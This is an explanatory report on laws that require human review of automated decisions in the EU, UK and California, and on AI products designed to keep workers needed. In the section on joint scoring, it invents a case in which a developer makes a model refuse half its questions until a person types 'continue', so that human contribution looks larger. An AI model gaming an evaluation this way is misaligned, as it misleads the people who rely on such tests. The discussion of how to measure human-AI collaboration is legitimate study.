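The judgment matters most to developers that produce the scores themselves. Ruth Boardman, a privacy lawyer, concludes that the duty to comply falls on the credit agency, not just the lender (Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*). A company that sells software for an employer to run would usually be in a different position, because the employer decides how to use its workers' data.

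### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the present wording, someone can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for an insurance contract if the insurer could easily have asked a claims handler to decide. One of the changes would have removed that argument by making clear that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

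Member states' governments appear to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text seemed to drop the changes to the article's structure. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises that position and lists changes to the GDPR on pseudonymised data, research and breach reporting, among others, but none to Article 22.

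The governments' position is not yet law, so the 2018 rule still applies. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament could still support the Commission's version.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 comes closest to regulating developers' choices about a product's form. A developer of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, which overseers should be able to recognise in themselves.

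Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision. An AI system could reject thousands of job applications a day while one person monitored it, as long as that person could understand and stop it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from surveillance footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

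The high-risk list includes AI for hiring, promoting and dismissing workers, judging creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include settling motor-insurance claims, so the developer of the hypothetical claims tool could probably ignore Article 14. The insurer would still have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR before letting the tool refuse a claim without human involvement.

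These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses on the list. EU legislators postponed them through the AI part of the omnibus, which they adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The National Law Review reported in July that the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet of how Article 14 affects product design, though some developers may have started preparing for it.

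### The UK's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, loosened the UK's restrictions on automated decisions. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. An organisation used to need one of Article 22's exceptions to automate a significant decision. It can now automate most such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health records, still face the old kind of restriction.

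The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This makes it harder to count a mere click as a human decision, but it doesn't settle what makes involvement meaningful. To judge this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can add further rules. The data protection regulator's guidance on the earlier law, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, has been under review since the Act passed.

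A British employer whose human review is only nominal may therefore fail the test without breaking the law. Its decisions would count as automated, and it could keep making them as long as it offered the safeguards. The main human check would then come after the decision, and only for people who ask for it. If 1,000 people receive an automated decision and 5% contest it, the employer has to review 50 cases.

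### Two California laws

From 1 July 2027, California will require human review of some dismissals under SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

Under the text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use the result if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system, and describe the data about them if they ask. If it emerges in court that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely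 primarily on the system.

To meet the corroboration requirement, the reviewer can use personnel files, colleagues' assessments or interviews, but can also use the same data that went into the system. A manager could therefore confirm a bad recommendation by checking it against the bad data that produced it.

The law is narrower than its supporters first wanted. HR Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that also covered hiring and promotion, partly because its notification rules applied to "even the most innocuous tools". Legislators also narrowed the 2026 bill. Earlier versions covered "deactivation", the usual term for removing a worker from an app, and would have let workers sue for damages. They would also have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but the final version gives them a description instead. A union contract can waive the final version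 if the contract includes other protections from algorithmic management.

SB 947 places no duties on developers, but it may influence what they can sell. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm CDF Labor Law, suggests checking whether contracts with software vendors cover transparency, access to data and help with compliance. An employer that has to describe the data behind a dismissal will probably prefer software that records that data.

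An older California law, SB 1120, has prohibited health insurers since January 2025 from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues may make those decisions, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. The batch denials reported at Cigna would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. But insurers can still use AI to approve care without a doctor's review.

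### A dismissal recommended by software

The differences between these laws are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a warehouse uses software to rank staff by how many items they pack per hour. One packer's rate falls because her scanner is faulty. The software recommends dismissing her, and her manager approves the dismissal in 30 seconds without opening her record.

| | EU (GDPR) | UK | California, from July 2027 |
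|---|---|---|---|
| Does the manager's approval count as human review? | Probably not | Probably not | No, because the manager corroborated nothing |
| Does the rule allow the dismissal? | Probably not | Yes, with safeguards | No |
| What can the packer do under it? | Complain to a regulator or sue | Make her case and obtain a human review | Ask about her data and complain to the Labor Commissioner |

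In the EU, the employer would struggle to use any of the exceptions. Employees can rarely give free consent to their employer, and it is hard to argue that an employment contract requires automated dismissal when a manager could decide.

In the UK, the packer could explain about the scanner, but only after learning of the decision. The answer would change if the software also counted days of sick leave, which are probably health data and so fall under the stricter rule. Unfair dismissal law might also help her.

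The California employer could comply by asking the manager to spend ten minutes comparing the ranking with the scanner's records. The two would match, because the ranking came from those records. The packer would receive a notice that a person had reviewed the decision, with the name of someone to contact, but the law gives her no right to a second review.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act would add duties for the software's developer, who might have to warn in the instructions that low scores can reflect faulty equipment. The warehouse would need to train the manager well enough to notice such cases. This would help the packer more than a signature would, if the manager had time to check for them.

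### Green's case against oversight laws

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, thinks such laws can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some demand meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research on how people respond to automated advice suggests they usually can't.

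He also argues that oversight laws make flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a government agency wants to use an algorithm that often wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud. Critics might persuade it to abandon the algorithm. But if the agency promises that an official will check every accusation, their objection loses much of its force, even if the official can't tell which accusations are wrong. The vendor can then say that the official makes the decisions, and the agency can use the official as a moral crumple zone.

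Green instead proposes requiring institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

This would suit a benefits agency better than a private warehouse, which doesn't normally need public approval for its management methods. The AI Act includes a weaker version. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers will have to assess its effects on people's rights and describe how humans will oversee it, but they won't have to prove that the oversight works.

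### Evidence that people do correct decisions

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the best evidence that human review of algorithms can work. They decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, helped by an algorithm that scores the risk in each case. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault.

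Another study of the county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was nine percentage points with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 with the algorithm's. The smaller gap shows that the workers changed the outcome, but does not by itself show that their decisions were better.

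These workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the details of the allegation, including some the algorithm did not have, and deciding on such reports was their main job. The manager in the warehouse had only the ranking. The Allegheny findings could fit Green's proposal, because he wants agencies to produce this sort of evidence before relying on human oversight.

Appeals can also change outcomes, partly because the person affected has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The health research organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage, the private version of American public health insurance for older people. In 2023, insurers fully or partly denied about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of these denials, but 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

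These denials were not necessarily automated. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the success rate does not show that four in five denials were wrong. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all denials that insurers reversed, just under 10%. A right to human review on request, like the UK's, could correct many individual mistakes while leaving most decisions as the software made them.

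### Why such laws may be stopgaps

Even effective laws may not last. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible responses to gradual disempowerment, but they expect such limits to be stopgaps. The limits prevent AI from producing some of the value it could, and the more value is lost, the more a company gains by evading the law or moving somewhere with looser rules.

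SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, or $120. If the penalty were the only risk, an employer would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of being caught was below 24% (120 ÷ 500). If the review cost $400, that threshold would rise to 80%. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so the real risk is greater, but a cheap nominal review may be safer for the employer than either skipping the review or doing it properly.

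As with the bottlenecks that Gwern describes, the pressure is weaker where a person adds little cost or delay. A warehouse loses almost nothing if a dismissal takes an extra day, so a law requiring human review of dismissals could stay in force for a long time.

Aviation shows that mandates can last, although they may shrink. American airlines must still have two pilots on every passenger jet, decades after autopilots took over much of the flying. But large jets once also carried a flight engineer, and airlines stopped needing one as manufacturers automated the job and regulators accepted a crew of two.

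Companies can try to persuade legislators to change these laws instead of breaking them. The UK has already loosened its rule and the EU has postponed Article 14, both partly in response to complaints about the cost of compliance. Those complaints will become more persuasive if competitors elsewhere prosper without human review. Neither change proves that human oversight will disappear, and the EU may well keep Article 22 as it is.

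### Whom these laws protect

Most of these laws protect the person affected by a decision, such as the packer or the borrower, but do much less to protect the jobs of the people who make decisions. If the warehouse's software recommends 200 dismissals a year and a proper review of each takes two hours, the law creates 400 hours of work a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job. If review were required only on request and 5% of those workers asked for it, the law would create 20 hours.

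The laws also regulate how an institution makes decisions, but do not require it to keep the workers affected. If the warehouse's executives decided to replace all their packers with robots, neither Article 22 nor SB 947 would stop them, because people would have made that decision. Laws on collective redundancies might require notice or consultation, but would not usually prevent the replacement.

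Influence depends on more than the number of jobs. Under SB 947, an employer can't use a recommendation that its reviewer has found misleading, so even one reviewer can block an unfair dismissal that relies on it. But the employer chooses the reviewer and can pick someone who rarely objects. The law forbids retaliation against employees who help enforce it, but it is unclear whether this would protect a manager who lost the reviewer role for rejecting too many recommendations.

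SB 1120 gives reviewers a stronger position, because if a doctor refuses to sign, the insurer can replace them only with another licensed professional. But doctors could lose this influence if California's legislators repealed the law, since insurers would not necessarily keep the requirement themselves.

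## Products designed to keep people needed

A developer can design a product that works better with a skilled person than without one. Employers would then keep the person because doing so would be profitable, even if no law required it. How much this helps depends on whether the product can compete with one that does the work alone, and whether its users keep some influence as well as their jobs.

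### The radiology experiment

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor and James Manyika argue that developers should build tools that collaborate with experts wherever AI can't yet do the whole job. Autor is one of the economists behind the five categories of technology, and Manyika is a Google executive. Their examples of collaboration tools include the stethoscope, which is useless to someone who doesn't know what to listen for. A dishwasher is an automation tool, since it needs no expertise. They think a tool that is meant to automate a job but only partly succeeds is also bad for collaboration, because it interferes with the expert's work.

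Autor and Manyika's main example is an MIT experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI tool called CheXpert. The tool alone did better than two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. (Autor and Manyika write that accuracy declined, a stronger claim than the one they quote from the researchers.) For some readings, the researchers also supplied the patient's medical history, which did help.

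The radiologists often overruled the tool when its predictions were confident and deferred to it when they were uncertain. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, which gave doctors a verdict to accept or reject with little indication of when to trust it, and which could not use the medical histories and conversations that doctors rely on. A more collaborative tool might mark a suspicious shadow, list two conditions that could cause it, and prompt the doctor to report whether the patient has had a fever. The doctor could then correct a particular mistake.

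This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test such a tool. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could learn to use the predictions better, hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI. A hospital that followed this advice and gave the AI 40% of its X-rays would need fewer radiologists to read the rest. The experiment can therefore support the case for partial replacement as well as for better collaboration.

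In aviation, a collaboration tool may work better than an automatic one. A head-up display shows a plane's speed, altitude and direction on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot is already flying the plane. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands itself. Pilots may use automatic landing in worse weather, which could explain part of the difference. But the display clearly does more to preserve pilots' influence, because the airline still depends on their skill.

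Autor and Manyika don't think collaboration is always better than automation, since some machines, such as lifts, are more useful when they run without human help. But they warn against automating too early, as General Motors did with a "factory of the future" it opened in Michigan in 1984. The robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed the plant in 1992.

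Their case for collaboration therefore depends on how soon AI can do whole jobs. In August 2025 they expected this to take most of the next decade. Although AI agents have since improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, they still fail most of its freelance projects. But a developer that chooses collaboration only because automation works badly will have no reason to continue once it improves enough.

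### Tools for electricians, patent examiners and couriers

Acemoglu and colleagues describe several collaboration tools that people already use. Schneider Electric, for example, developed the Electrician's Assistant, which helps electricians and engineers find faults. A worker enters photographs and other details of the equipment, and the tool compares them with a database of earlier problems and suggests what to try next. It also drafts maintenance reports and translates them for the client. Engineers with graduate degrees used to write these reports from sensor data and help requests. The engineer can now correct the tool's recommendations before they go out.

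Engineers who use the tool reportedly finish these reports in half the time. That makes the tool easy to sell, but its effect on jobs depends on how much new work the company finds. If reports took up 40% of an engineer's week, halving the time would free 20% of it, so four engineers could do the work of five. Acemoglu and colleagues expect demand and wages to rise because it lets people take on harder problems, but they have no wage data. They also acknowledge that less experienced technicians may compete with senior ones.

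The engineers who remain probably keep much of their influence, because the employer still needs people who can tell when a recommendation is wrong. This would change if clients started accepting reports that no engineer had checked.

Examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention is new enough for a patent. They used to search earlier patents by keyword and could spend a full day going through thousands of documents for one application. A tool called More Like This now finds documents similar to one the examiner has marked as relevant, even if the wording differs. Examiners can also specify which parts of an invention matter most. The tool returns results in seconds, whereas the old search tool took hours.

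By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. That figure counts anyone who tried a feature once, and it does not show whether examiners make better decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided examiners use the time they save for deeper comparisons. If examiners only do the same work faster, the office may need fewer of them.

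The patent office has no competitors, so its use of the tool is weak evidence of whether a private firm could keep people in charge and still compete. Examiners still decide which inventions get legal protection, which preserves an important part of their influence. But they can weigh only the documents they see, and an examiner who trusts the tool's ranking may never open the earlier patent that should have defeated an application.

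The clearest results come from a simpler product. Couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which is difficult for couriers with hearing impairments. They completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than hearing couriers with similar experience. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that this closed the gap in reviews, and that couriers with hearing impairments went on to outperform their hearing colleagues.

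This tool makes deliveries go more smoothly, so the platform has good reason to keep it. It gave couriers better access to the job, but no say over how the platform assigns orders or sets pay.

### Drago's three proposals

Drago wants to go further than adding assistants to existing jobs by giving each person an AI model trained on their data and aligned only with their values. Such a model could use tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but seldom write down, and so might do some tasks better than a standard model. Drago imagines billions of these models doing work and trading information for their users, who would benefit from the earnings.

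For example, a claims handler may have learned over 20 years which garages exaggerate their estimates. A model trained on her experience could check estimates for several insurers. It would replace her in the task, but if she owned it, she would keep an income and could withdraw the model from any insurer that treated customers unfairly.

That power might not last. Her employer probably owns the files she learned from, and an insurer could save the model's answers and train its own model on them. The 60 handlers also know many of the same garages, so if each offered a model, the insurer might need only one, and the handlers would have to compete on price.

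Drago also proposes spreading AI capability much more widely, to keep a few companies from controlling the most important AI. He suggests open-source models, models that run on people's own computers, training across many separate machines, and new kinds of finance for small businesses. People could then own a larger share of what AI produces, which would give them influence through property even if nobody needed their work. However, a cheap model that helps a bookkeeper start a firm can also let her clients do without a bookkeeper.

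His remaining proposal is to build narrow superhuman systems, such as AlphaFold, instead of one system that can do everything. Scientists still decide which proteins to study with AlphaFold and what to do with the results. Narrow systems can compete very well at the task they are built for. But they would protect people's role only while general agents remained poor at directing them, since an agent could run AlphaFold too.

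Drago argues that the three together could match the performance of a single powerful system, but he calls both possibilities "extraordinarily speculative".

### Workshop Labs and Thinking Machines

Drago's company, Workshop Labs, advertises "AI that makes you irreplaceable". Its product, Garden, learns from a user's emails, documents and calendar. It is meant to pick up the user's style and areas of knowledge and point out things they should be thinking about. Garden is closer to a personal assistant than to a model that earns its owner an income.

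A model that captures what makes a worker unusual could also help an employer replace that worker, so control over the data matters more here than for most assistants. Workshop Labs promises users complete privacy, which helps people who choose Garden for themselves but not those whose employers train their own models on company email.

Thinking Machines is a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), the company describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". It offers Tinker, a service for customising AI models, and in July 2026 it released its own model, Inkling, which anyone can download and adapt.

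In May, Thinking Machines had previewed a product designed more directly for collaboration. *Interaction Models* describes a system that processes sound, video and text in slices of 200 milliseconds while producing sound and text, so it can listen, watch and speak at the same time. A second model does slower reasoning in the background. A programmer could ask the system to speak up when they write a bug, and could interrupt it as soon as it misunderstands them.

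Thinking Machines argues that people are losing their place in work that still needs them "because the interface has no room for them". It quotes another developer's description of a leading model as less clearly useful when people worked with it at a keyboard than when it ran alone for a long time. If the company is right, some replacement results from poor interfaces, and a developer could reverse it without making the model less capable.

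In one test, the preview model responded in 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's real-time voice model on its lowest reasoning setting. It scored 43.4% on a test of how well voice models follow instructions in conversation, while OpenAI's model scored 48.5% on its highest setting. But these tests did not measure whether anyone did better work with the model. Thinking Machines has said it will fund research into better measures of collaboration.

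Thinking Machines may struggle to compete. Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* points out that the largest developers can offer something similar. If they did, it would hurt the company but could bring a more collaborative design to far more people. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company does not claim its Inkling model is the strongest available, and is betting that businesses care more about customising it.

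Customers can adapt an AI model to assist workers or to replace them. A hospital could adapt Inkling, Thinking Machines' model, to work with its nurses, while an insurer could adapt it to settle claims without handlers. The company's *Inkling* (2026) promotes the model's ability to write code and use tools as an agent. By letting customers download the model, Thinking Machines gives up much of its control over how many workers they keep.

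### Scoring a person and an AI together

Developers tend to improve what they measure, and most AI tests measure systems working without a person. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve tasks together. These tests could directly measure whether a system is helpful and whether people can understand it.

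Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). They argue that comparing AI working alone with people working alone implicitly gives the field the goal of replacing people at each task. Two of them also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Joint scores would give the developer of the claims tool a reason to choose the version that explains its uncertainty to handlers, even though that version does worse alone. The developer could then train its next model to explain its uncertainty better.

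A joint score can still reward replacement, as these invented results show:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Model Y | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The person adds 20 percentage points to model X's score and nothing to model Y's, yet model Y has the higher joint score. An evaluation meant to keep people needed would therefore have to measure how much the person adds as well as the joint score. But if developers were rewarded only for how much the person adds, they could increase it by making the AI worse on its own. For example, they could make model Y refuse to answer half the questions until the person typed "continue", so that the person raised the score without helping to answer the questions.

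Joint tests are also expensive. If a freelancer with AI needed five hours for each of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, one round of testing would take 1,200 hours and cost $48,000 at $40 an hour. A developer comparing ten versions of a model would have to pay for ten rounds. It could save money by having another AI play the freelancer, but it would then learn little about how people work with the model.

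*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real labour-market tasks, discusses the proposal as part of a growing literature on people working with AI. It also mentions research in which letting people give feedback reduced their trust in a system even when the system became more accurate, so developers can't judge a collaborative design just by asking users whether they like it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the proposers' own centaur evaluations are still in preparation. There is no evidence yet that they have changed what any major developer builds.

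### What happened to chess teams

The main objection to all these products is that the person's contribution shrinks as AI improves. Chess is the usual example, and it gave centaur evaluations their name.

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played a match in Spain against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov's advantage in calculating moves mattered less when both players had a machine to do it.

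For a while, knowing how to work with chess programs was a valuable skill. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their method, which involved comparing the programs' suggestions and deciding which positions to examine more deeply.

That advantage did not last. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) notes Kasparov's observation that the human role changed as programs grew stronger. According to Gwern, human mistakes were increasingly deciding these games only two years after the amateurs' win. The best programs now play far better than any grandmaster, so a person who overrules them will usually choose a worse move.

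If other work followed the same path as chess, a new skill could become obsolete before most people had time to learn it. This is a serious problem for products that promise to keep people valuable by giving them new expert tasks. But chess is unusually easy for a machine to master. The rules never change, and the program can practise by playing itself millions of times. It also has complete information about the board, whereas a radiologist may know something that isn't in the X-ray.

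### What people might still contribute

The Tribune's *AI should amplify, not replace, human judgment* reports Thinking Machines' argument that much useful knowledge is local, tacit and always changing, so a model trained in one place cannot fully capture it. A nurse, for example, may know that a particular patient says he is fine whenever his daughter is in the room. A hospital would find it hard to replace the nurse with a system that had only his test results, and this gives her some influence.

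But people get local knowledge by doing the work. If AI agents dealt with patients all day, the agents would collect much of the new information, and the nurse's knowledge would gradually go out of date. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to keep people in work they already do, but a weaker reason to bring them back after AI has taken over. Workers' local knowledge lasts best in jobs where people will confide only in another person.

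Accountability gives employers another reason to keep people, because an AI system has no career to lose. An engineer who approves a bridge can lose their licence if it collapses, so they have a reason to check the design and are well placed to refuse approval. This protects human influence if the engineer can actually say no, but an employer that only wants someone to blame can use a nominal reviewer. Developers might also agree to pay for their systems' mistakes, and some customers would then no longer want a person's signature.

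Customers may also prefer people. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for about two decades, yet audiences still follow human players and mostly ignore matches between programs. Better AI doesn't weaken this preference, because the person is part of what the audience pays for. In customer service, Klarna began recruiting again so that its customers could always speak to a person.

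Of these three reasons, customers' preference for people may survive competition best, but it gives workers the least influence. It is strongest in work such as entertainment, hospitality and care. If waiters went on strike, their customers would be annoyed, but the government could still collect taxes and run the army. A country could have many such jobs even if its most powerful institutions needed almost no workers.
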